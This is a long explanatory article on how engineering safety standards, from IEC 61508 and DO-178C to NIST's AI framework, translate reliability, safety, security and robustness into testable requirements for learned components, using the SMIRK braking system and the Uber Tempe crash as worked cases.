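# Reliability, safety and security as AI design principles: what engineering standards for robustness would have to show

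## Reliability, safety, security and robustness, and how engineers show them

Reliability, safety, security and robustness are properties that engineers have long demanded of systems whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, railway signals and chemical plants. Since 2019 governments have asked for the same properties in artificial intelligence. In the older industries, engineers have a settled procedure for turning each property into requirements that a product can pass or fail, and for checking whether it meets them. They developed this procedure for machinery and hand-written software. Many AI systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing as rules, and some of the old kinds of evidence do not work for it.

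### Four properties that come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not anything in the system has failed. Security is protection against people who try to misuse the system or make it fail. Robustness is how well the system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those expected.

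A product can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable. A car's camera system is reliable if it does exactly what its makers specified on every journey. If the makers overlooked how a pedestrian looks in fog, it is also unsafe, and no repair will help because nothing is broken. Carmakers have a separate standard for this kind of harm, ISO 21448. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it as a complement to the older standards, which deal with faults. Conversely, a train whose brakes come on at the slightest fault in a signalling circuit may often strand its passengers, which makes it unreliable, but it is safe as long as standing still is harmless.

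Learned components are often reliable without being robust. The National Academies describe a robot that grasps objects well under normal conditions but succeeds much less often when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. A reliability figure for normal conditions would be accurate but of little use to a buyer with a different gripper.

People confuse safety and security more than any other pair of these principles. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, argues that this causes problems for engineers. In one of Zhao's examples, the makers of an automated car have a safeguard for every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on wireless software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the perception system. Even if the makers' list of accidents is complete, they can no longer conclude from it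 that the car is safe. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the accident analysis without asking who could tamper with the updates.

Zhao follows the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in distinguishing safety, which concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns the harm its surroundings do to the system. A security failure can make a system unsafe, as when a cyberattack disables a train's brakes. A safety measure can also weaken security, as when an intruder steals a maintenance password meant for emergencies.

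### What the AI principles ask for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. Under Principle 1.4, as ministers revised it in 2024, AI systems should "function appropriately" and "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks" throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions". People should also be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The principle sets no numerical threshold for "appropriately" or "unreasonable" and specifies no test.

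The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines its terms more exactly in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The definitions come from international standards. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and NIST includes uses that nobody anticipated. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A secure system keeps its data and functions confidential, intact and available by shutting out unauthorised users.

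These definitions indicate what a developer should measure, but not how much is enough. NIST leaves both the metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. Where a sector has no established rule, the organisation should set a reasonable tolerance. Two companies could therefore choose very different tolerances for the same product and both follow the framework.

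The omission is reasonable because a film recommender and a flight controller need different thresholds, and a document for every sector has to leave those to someone else. The same difficulty applies to Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which puts similar terms into law for high-risk systems. But NIST also concedes that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that a risk framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody can settle the tolerances. NIST is now revising the document and, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, also released a concept note in April 2026 for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

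NIST advises AI developers to take cues on safety from fields such as transport and healthcare. Those fields can offer a way to work out a pass mark for a specific function in a specific place.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a pressure vessel filled beyond what it can withstand or a train on an occupied track. Risk combines how often the harm would occur with how severe it would be, so engineers can compare very rare reactor meltdowns and fairly frequent car crashes on the same scale. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context.

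The National Academies define a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level. Engineers cannot set that level alone, and the committee wants companies, regulators and the public to join the discussion. The tolerable level also depends on context. The same aircraft may have one limit in airline service and another in the air force, and the Wright brothers accepted risks that nobody would accept from an airline. The method has a strong record in commercial aviation. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

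The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The IEC's teaching material uses the example of a pressure vessel to show the steps in order.

Engineers start with hazard analysis, listing the ways the plant could hurt someone and tracing each one to its causes. They find that the vessel can rupture if the pressure climbs unchecked, and from this they work out what a safeguard has to do. They then use risk assessment to determine how dependable the safeguard must be. Suppose that without a safeguard a rupture would kill someone about once in ten years, and that the tolerable rate is once in 1,500 years. The safeguard then has to cut the risk by a factor of 150.

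Both results go into the safety requirement. In the IEC's (2022) version, valve Y should open within two seconds when the pressure in the vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and should reduce risk by a factor of 150. Anyone with a pressure gauge and a stopwatch can check whether a valve opens at the right pressure and in time. Checking the risk reduction takes more evidence, but a valve can fail that requirement too.

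Engineers then design the safeguard, choosing a sensor, a controller and a valve and deciding which of them to duplicate. Next comes verification, in which they check that the system meets its requirements, for example that the valve opens in two seconds at 2.6 bar. They also need validation, which means checking that a system meeting those requirements would keep this vessel from bursting. If the vessel bursts at 2.5 bar, a valve can pass verification and still be useless.

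Mistakes of that kind are frequent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, and the IEC reproduces its breakdown of the primary causes. Faulty specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The percentages are rough because there were so few incidents. Still, in almost half of the cases the specification itself was faulty, so checking the finished system against it could not have revealed the main problem.

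The last step is monitoring, in which operators watch the running system for wear and odd behaviour, repair it, and revisit the hazard analysis when someone changes the plant. In many industries, the makers collect all the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

Engineers usually draw the development part of this sequence as a V. They work down the left side from requirements for the whole system to the design of each component, with implementation at the bottom. Testers then work up the right side, checking single components, then subsystems, then the complete system, each against the document at the same height on the left. The V-model strongly emphasises the early documents because, as the National Academies note, an error found late costs far more to correct than one that engineers catch while analysing requirements. Many software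 teams now prefer a loop of constant small releases, but the V remains the reference in safety-critical work.

### Integrity levels and their numbers

A large plant has many safety functions, and standards grade them by how bad a failure would be. The grade sets how much evidence a function needs. IEC 61508 has four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a function, such as "open valve Y", not to the whole product.

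Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that the standard measures failure in two ways. A relief valve sits idle until it is needed, so engineers ask how likely it is to fail when that happens. For an electronic steering system, which runs continuously, they ask how likely it is to fail dangerously in any given hour.

| Level | Risk reduction | Chance of failing on demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
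|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The pressure valve has a factor of 150, which means it may fail to open on no more than one demand in 150. This puts it in SIL 2. For continuous functions, even the lowest grade is strict. A function that only just reaches SIL 1 fails dangerously about once in eleven years of non-stop operation, and one that only just reaches SIL 4 does so about once in 11,000 years.

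An integrity level sets requirements for how developers work as well as numerical targets. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how fast from records of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, but a wrong line of code or a gap in the specification causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise. Engineers call this a systematic failure. According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and integrity levels were introduced because systematic failures mattered more as systems grew complex. A higher level therefore requires more redundancy, stricter design rules and more thorough testing. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, also grades development work by how serious a failure would be. A neural network's mistakes are mostly systematic too. The same image run through the same network will normally give the same wrong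 answer, and engineers have no wear records from which to estimate how often the network will fail.

Road vehicles and aircraft have their own grades, called ASIL and DAL respectively. European rules limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane to one in a billion per flight hour, according to the training company Sassofia (2024). Regulators call this "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the failure to happen in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

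The figure comes from a division set out by the International Federation of Airworthiness. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. The calculation assumes that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion per hour. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions would need a limit of one in 10 billion per hour for each.

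Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and from how many parts would have to fail together. They can't measure it by flying one aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The European rules also require designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however small its failure probability, and the aircraft must survive that failure.

### Training, testing and the operational design domain

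A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into output numbers, such as a score for "pedestrian". The output depends on adjustable numbers inside the network, often millions of them, called weights. In supervised learning, the usual approach for perception, people first label a large set of example pictures. A training program then runs the network on the examples, measures how far each output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. No one ever writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The basic training of a language model works in much the same way, but it needs no human labels because the next word of the text serves as the right answer.

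Developers then test the network on pictures that they kept out of training, since a network can do well on familiar ones by memorising them. If it gets 20 out of 1,000 wrong, they estimate an error rate of 2%. That may be excellent for ordinary software, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at 2% the network misreads 720 of them. Most of these errors do no harm, because the next picture corrects them or nothing important was in view. Even so, the network alone falls far short of a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so other parts of the system have to make up the difference.

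The 2% also holds only for pictures like those in the test. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Test photographs from the same collection would probably show bears in snow too, so the classifier would score well for the wrong reason. Because training reduces the average error, the network also tends to do best on common cases and worse on rare ones, but a safety engineer may care most about a case that comes up once a year.

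Learned components fit awkwardly into the V-model, in which each test on the right checks the system against a written document on the left. The National Academies point out that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which can never be complete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Developers have to assume that the network behaves sensibly between those examples, which is hard to ensure for some algorithms. To keep the checking independent, the committee advises that a separate team decide what verification data it needs and collect the data itself.

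Safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely in everything it does. The techniques for building AI differ greatly from those that the safety standards recommend. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, concludes that this leaves a gap which developers will have to fill with "alternative safety arguments", and that the field has not yet agreed on good practice.

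Reliability always means reliability "under stated conditions", and this part of the older method carries over directly to automated systems. Developers write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work as its operational design domain, or ODD. The National Academies give the example of a car that drives itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. The ODD limits what the makers have to show, so they need no evidence about snow if the car never drives itself in snow.

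The car then has to detect when it has left its domain. It can get its position from satellite navigation, but to detect fog or failing light it needs cameras and probably another learned component to interpret the images. That component also makes errors, so the car will sometimes keep driving in weather nobody tested it in. If the developers make the detector more sensitive, it raises more false alarms on clear days.

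A system that correctly identifies the weather on a dry motorway at noon can still encounter a type of vehicle that appeared in none of its training pictures. For systems in such open settings, the committee wants developers to detect novelties in service, collect data on them and retrain the network. What developers learn from monitoring then adds to the specification, and they need to verify the changed network again.

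## Writing a requirement that a learned component can fail

No test can show that a product fails the requirement "the system shall be robust", because the requirement does not specify which conditions count or how many failures are too many. If a supplier shows a network working in drizzle and a customer shows it failing in sleet, both can claim to be right. To write a requirement that a product can fail, engineers have to specify eight things: the hazard, what the whole system must do about it, how much of that duty falls to the learned component, the operating conditions, a metric, a threshold, a level of confidence, and a rule for counting failures. Most of these are obvious for a pressure valve, but for a camera that has to recognise people, engineers have to decide each one, and a careless decision can make the requirement worthless.

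SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, code, images and test results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, which may partly explain why such documents are scarce.

### From a hazard to the component's share

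SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When that falls below four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

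The team's hazard analysis found two ways SMIRK could hurt someone. It might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something like a traffic cone, which the team called "ghost braking". This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The system safety requirement covers both hazards by requiring SMIRK to start emergency braking "if and only if" the vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian. Each hazard needs its own numerical limit, since a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would meet a limit on misses alone.

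The recognition component's part of the requirement is to identify the pedestrian whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision. The team took the required accuracy, 93% within 80 metres, from a worked example in a published guide and adapted most of the other limits from earlier research. It checked that 93% was feasible for SMIRK but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of deaths, so a network could meet the target without anyone knowing how many people the car would hit.

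Aviation engineers can derive such a figure from the top down. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning is a minor failure, because the pilots should see the sign themselves, and aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the possible causes using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. The network is allowed to miss a sign on 4 in 10,000 flights, which Pai halves to 2 in 10,000 signs because an average flight passes two. Given the aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilot's reaction time, the detector has 12 images in which to confirm each sign. Pai notes that current aviation guidance does not explain how to convert such a limit into a score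 for the network.

### Writing the operating conditions

Since a trained network's mistakes are systematic, not random, it may seem odd to give it a probability of failure. Pai's definition puts the chance into the inputs:

probability of failure = the sum, over all inputs the network gets wrong, of the probability that each input occurs

A network's failure rate therefore depends on the mix of roads, weather and people it encounters, and a failure-rate threshold is meaningless until that mix is specified. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies it.

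Borg and colleagues based theirs on a US government taxonomy and deliberately kept it small. Its main entries fall under four headings:

- Physical infrastructure: single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, in open green countryside.
- Operational constraints: a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic.
- Objects: at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.
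- Environment: clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, headlights off and no dirt on the sensors.

These entries are useful because the team could generate data from them, which it could not have done from an entry such as "normal traffic conditions". For the limit on walking speed, it generated images of figures moving at one, two, three and four metres per second. It combined these speeds with seven walking angles and ten distances, from either side of the road, and added figures walking along the road, for a total of 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures.

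### What counts as a failure

SMIRK's network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds, and the simulator supplies the true box. The team counts a detection as correct if the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together, and as a false alarm if they overlap less. If the network draws no box around a pedestrian, the team counts a miss.

Under this rule, most of the false alarms left in the final system were detections of distant children whose boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been correct. The accuracy figure also divides correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so the network gets no credit for correctly finding nobody. Such images made up about 5,500 of the roughly 6,100 within 80 metres that earned no credit.

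A separate group of engineers tested the network on images that were not used to develop it. The table shows their results for the pedestrian detector alone and with the anomaly detector switched on.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
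| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all four requirements as written. The detector alone raises too many false alarms. Adding the anomaly detector removes them, but it also rejects real pedestrians, which pushes the share of bad five-frame runs above 1%. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system passes because they judged the last row against a limit of 3%, but their written requirement that 99% of runs be good allows only 1%. In a commercial project, an assessor would have to check which limit the hazard analysis supports.

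The wording of the system requirement caused a different problem. SMIRK only has to "commence" braking, so the team passed every simulated encounter in which braking began. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second at impact. Perhaps no brake could have prevented that collision, but the team would have had to show this if the requirement had covered collisions or impact speed.

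SMIRK's requirements also don't specify a confidence level, which is how sure the testers must be that a good result was not luck. The verification set's more than 200,000 images with a pedestrian can give a false sense of certainty, because they show only three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a road worker. The real sample size is closer to three for a claim that the network recognises people whatever they look like.

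### From frames to encounters

Most scores for a vision network are averages over single images, but a car's camera records a pedestrian over a sequence of frames. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the brakes engage only if it detects the pedestrian in at least three of five frames. The car then fails to brake if the network misses the pedestrian in three or more of the five.

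If each miss is independent of the others, like a roll of dice, the probability of failure is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 1.2 encounters in 1,000. At the other extreme, the misses are fully correlated: the network either recognises this pedestrian in every frame or, perhaps because of an unusual coat, in none. Then 50 encounters in 1,000 fail. Both networks have the same score per frame, but one is about 43 times as dangerous as the other.

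A small group of pedestrians who are hard to detect can cause most of the failures. If the network never detects one pedestrian in 100 and misses the rest independently in about 4% of frames, its overall miss rate is still 5%, but it fails in nearly 11 encounters in 1,000.

SMIRK's results show that real misses cluster. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed about 0.14% of pedestrians. If those misses had been independent, only about three of the 152,395 five-frame runs would have contained two or more, but the testers found 201. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on the next. The anomaly detector's design guarantees clustering, because once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it for the rest of the encounter.

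The same arithmetic can be run backwards to set a threshold. If the component may fail in 2 encounters in 10,000, the three-in-five rule permits a miss rate of about 2.7% per frame when misses are independent, but only 0.02% when they are fully correlated. A team that doesn't know how its misses cluster can't choose between those figures, so it does better to put the requirement on the encounter itself. With illustrative numbers, the finished sentence might read:

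> Within the written ODD, when a pedestrian is less than four seconds from collision, the component shall detect the pedestrian in at least three of the first five frames. The failure rate shall be no more than 2 in 10,000 encounters, shown with 95% confidence on encounters not used in development. Each encounter counts once, and an encounter in which the anomaly detector rejects the pedestrian counts as a failure.

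A tester can fail a product on that requirement, although showing that a product meets it takes many encounters. A companion requirement would have to limit ghost braking.

### How changing labels defeated the system in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system computed in the last seconds before the crash.

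| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
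| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar first detected her when the car was more than 100 metres from the point of impact, and the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop from 45 mph within the system's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. But the software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions, and it discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it had no record of her moving sideways. It treated an "other" object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane.

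When the system finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, the same hazard that SMIRK's team called ghost braking. After that second, even the hardest permitted braking could not have prevented the crash, so the system only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Better labels would have helped, but a wrong label did not have to be fatal, because a car should avoid a vehicle, a bicycle and a pedestrian alike. The system lacked a requirement that the tracking software around the detector shall keep an object's past positions when its label changes. Uber changed the software to do this after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, though this is Uber's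 own estimate for a case it already knew in detail.

The car was also inside its ODD. Uber allowed testing on mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The NTSB lists no condition about people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though the software assigned them no goal and could predict their crossing only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. If Uber had written an "objects" heading like SMIRK's, it would have had to cover this case or exclude it, and it could hardly have excluded such crossings on a city street.

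The NTSB named the human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause rather than the detector. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Still, a weakness similar to the detector's appeared in a later crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the car sped up while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone in time. Later the system lost track of her although its sensors still showed her.

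### Data in place of a specification

All these requirements use the word "pedestrian" without defining it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that developers use machine learning for tasks like detecting pedestrians because they can't write a clear specification. A pedestrian may be a toddler, someone in a wheelchair or a person behind a large umbrella, and nobody can list all the pixel patterns they produce. The National Academies observed that, in practice, the training examples act as the specification.

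One response is to write requirements for the data. Borg and colleagues wanted their images to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and turned each word into checks. For example, the images had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and a labelled box could be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. They also deleted the word "sufficient" from requirements borrowed from earlier work, because a tester could not check it.

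A complete data set can still leave a gap in what the network learns. SMIRK's ODD includes road workers, and so does its data set. But the team put its only road worker among the verification images, so neither network was trained on one. Switching on the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses in the verification set, 2,546 of them on images of the road worker. The detector had probably learned to treat his appearance as an anomaly. Only a breakdown by type of person reveals this. A data requirement therefore has to specify whether it covers the training data, the verification data or both.

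Developers also test with scenario catalogues, which list the situations a system must handle. SMIRK's team divided each feature of an encounter, such as the pedestrian's appearance, walking angle and distance, into a few classes, which gave 2,430 combinations. The team used a program to cut these to 25, aiming to include every pair of classes at least once. Testing pairs is reasonable if most failures need only two conditions to coincide, but it can miss a failure that needs three.

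The 25 scenarios can't cover even every pair of appearance and walking angle, because six appearances and five angles make 30 pairs. Only one scenario has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car, and it is the one that ended in a collision at almost full speed.

Catalogues and data requirements also have a deeper limit, because someone has to think of each entry. Borg and colleagues remark that nothing appears in the simulator unless they put it there. They had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the network could tell simple shapes from people. All the children in the simulator's library were boys and all the road workers were men, so no requirement could produce a test with a female road worker. Data collected on real roads are more varied, but developers can't be sure what those data contain.

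### Thresholds taken from human sight

Hu and colleagues use people as the reference in place of the missing definition. If a change to an image doesn't stop people from recognising a car, it shouldn't stop the network either. To quantify this, they measured how much frost, blur, noise and similar changes degrade an image, on a scale from 0 for no visible harm to 1 for total loss.

They then showed pictures to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. For each kind of change, they looked for the point where people did significantly worse. With frost, people stayed accurate up to 0.84 on the scale and kept giving the same answer as for the clear picture up to 0.91. These limits set two requirements for the network. Its accuracy must not fall with frost up to 0.84, and its answers must stay as consistent with frost up to 0.91 as they are with barely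 visible frost.

A network can do well on one of the two requirements and poorly on the other. When images were compressed, one network ranked second of seven at keeping its accuracy but last at keeping its answers unchanged. For a car that tracks an object over several frames, answers that change from frame to frame are a problem even when average accuracy is good.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network could fail with little or no measured loss. With noise added to the pictures, a widely used network called ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy. That estimate had a standard error of 0.61 points, so the true loss could plausibly have been as high as 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points. A network passes only if this upper figure is no higher than zero. Several networks showed no measured loss of consistency under some changes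 and still failed, because the test was too small to rule out a slight loss. Requiring a confidence level puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can meet it with a better network or more tests.

The method is narrower than its slogan suggests. The experiments tested only whether a picture contained a car, and the thresholds don't carry over to other kinds of picture. For a set of small, blurry images, the frost limit for accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.61. The accuracy requirement is also relative to performance on clear pictures, so a network that recognises only a third of the cars in them passes if it does equally well on frosted ones. Developers therefore need to set a separate minimum accuracy for clear conditions. The method sets no requirement where people can't see, as in dense fog, although a car with radar could reasonably be held to one.

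### From plain language to automatic checks

Engineers write most requirements in ordinary English, which is ambiguous even when no neural network is involved. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose using language models to help resolve the ambiguity. Their example is a rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model rewrites this requirement in several ways, using a restricted form of English in which each sentence has only one meaning. The tool then shows the engineer sequences of events that some versions allow and others forbid, and the engineer rejects the versions that don't match the intended meaning. Software translates the remaining version into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, next or eventually, and uses it to look for conflicts with other requirements and to generate tests.

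A second tool would check the rover's camera images against the formula. It would use a model trained on pictures and captions to score how well each image matches a phrase such as "traffic cone", and treat any score above 0.4 as a match. Mavridou and colleagues propose this tool but have not evaluated it. Because it also relies on a learned component and a threshold, it would need its own requirement and test results.

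Engineers have more practical experience with the formal part. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers expressed 20 requirements for the arm in restricted English with fixed rules about time, covering matters such as choosing a grip point, avoiding collisions and limiting force. They proved some properties before operation and checked others with runtime monitors. The monitors caught faults the engineers had planted, and trials on a physical testbed exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

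Such tools work best on requirements about order, timing and measurable quantities. The rule missing in Tempe, that an object keeps its history when its label changes, is one of these. A monitor could have flagged the first violation about five seconds before the crash, without determining whether the object was a pedestrian.

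## Why code-based assurance tells little about a neural network

Once engineers have written a testable requirement for a component, they need evidence that the component meets it. For ordinary flight software, much of that evidence comes from the code. Engineers read it, link every part of it to a requirement and measure how much of it their tests have run. The DO-178C standard sets out this work, and aviation authorities in the US and Europe accept it. A neural network also runs as code, so developers can try the same steps on it, but some become trivial and others impossible.

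### How DO-178C builds confidence in ordinary code

DO-178C grades software on five levels, from A to E. Each level has a number of objectives, which are results the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the source code agrees with the detailed requirements. The testing company Rapita Systems gives these counts:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code tests must exercise |
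|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but at level A the developer must meet more of the objectives "with independence", which the software company Ansys explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item.

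Engineers start with requirements, break them down until they are detailed enough to program from, and record which lines of code implement each one. They follow these links in both directions to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement covers. Reviewers also read the code to check that its logic matches the detailed requirements.

Testers then write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and include abnormal inputs. A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. If a part never runs, the testers missed a case, the requirements have a gap, or the code should not be there. The tests show that the program does what it should, and coverage helps engineers argue that it does nothing unintended. DO-178C leaves some of this reasoning unstated, and a NASA project for the FAA, the US aviation regulator,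 later wrote it out as an explicit argument.

At level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, panels on the wing that destroy lift after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough:

| Test | Wheels on ground | Throttle at idle | Correct result |
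|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Spoilers go up |
| 2 | Yes | No | Spoilers stay down |
| 3 | No | Yes | Spoilers stay down |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the throttle, and tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels, so together they show that each condition affects the result. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". Test 1 alone runs every statement, and the program passes it. Adding a test in which both conditions are false makes the decision come out both true and false, and the program still passes. But it fails tests 2 and 3, and test 3 shows that the spoilers could go up in flight.

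MC/DC also requires relatively few tests. According to the tool maker LDRA, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so six conditions need at least seven, while testing every combination would take 64.

### What the same steps show for a network

A network on board an aircraft consists of a program and a file of weights. The program, called the inference code, multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, and every practice in DO-178C can be applied to it. But a network that recognises pedestrians and one that recognises runways would use much the same program and differ mostly in their weights.

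An engineer can trace the requirement "multiply each input by its weight" to a line of the inference code, but nobody can trace "detect a pedestrian in a wheelchair" to particular weights. Training adjusted all the weights together, and a single weight may affect the network's response to wheelchairs, umbrellas and empty roads. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that people can't interpret the weights, which limits how directly requirements can be linked to the implementation.

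Losing the ability to trace implementation back to requirements is more serious. In ordinary code, this tracing exposes functions nobody requested. It could not have exposed the bear classifier's reliance on snow, because no identifiable part of the network was labelled "snow". Developers can still trace a requirement to the data they collected for it, and a finished network to the data and settings that produced it. Those records help them find the cause of a fault, but they don't show what the network learned.

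Code review has the same limit. A reviewer can spot an error in the multiplication but sees only a long list of numbers in the weights file. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) estimates how many of the methods in ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in road-vehicle electronics, still apply to such components, giving more weight to methods the standard recommends more strongly. If a component has a specification but people can't interpret its workings, only 26% of the verification methods still apply, compared with 97% of the testing methods. If people can interpret it but it has no specification, about half of each still apply. A pedestrian detector has no specification, and people can't interpret its workings.

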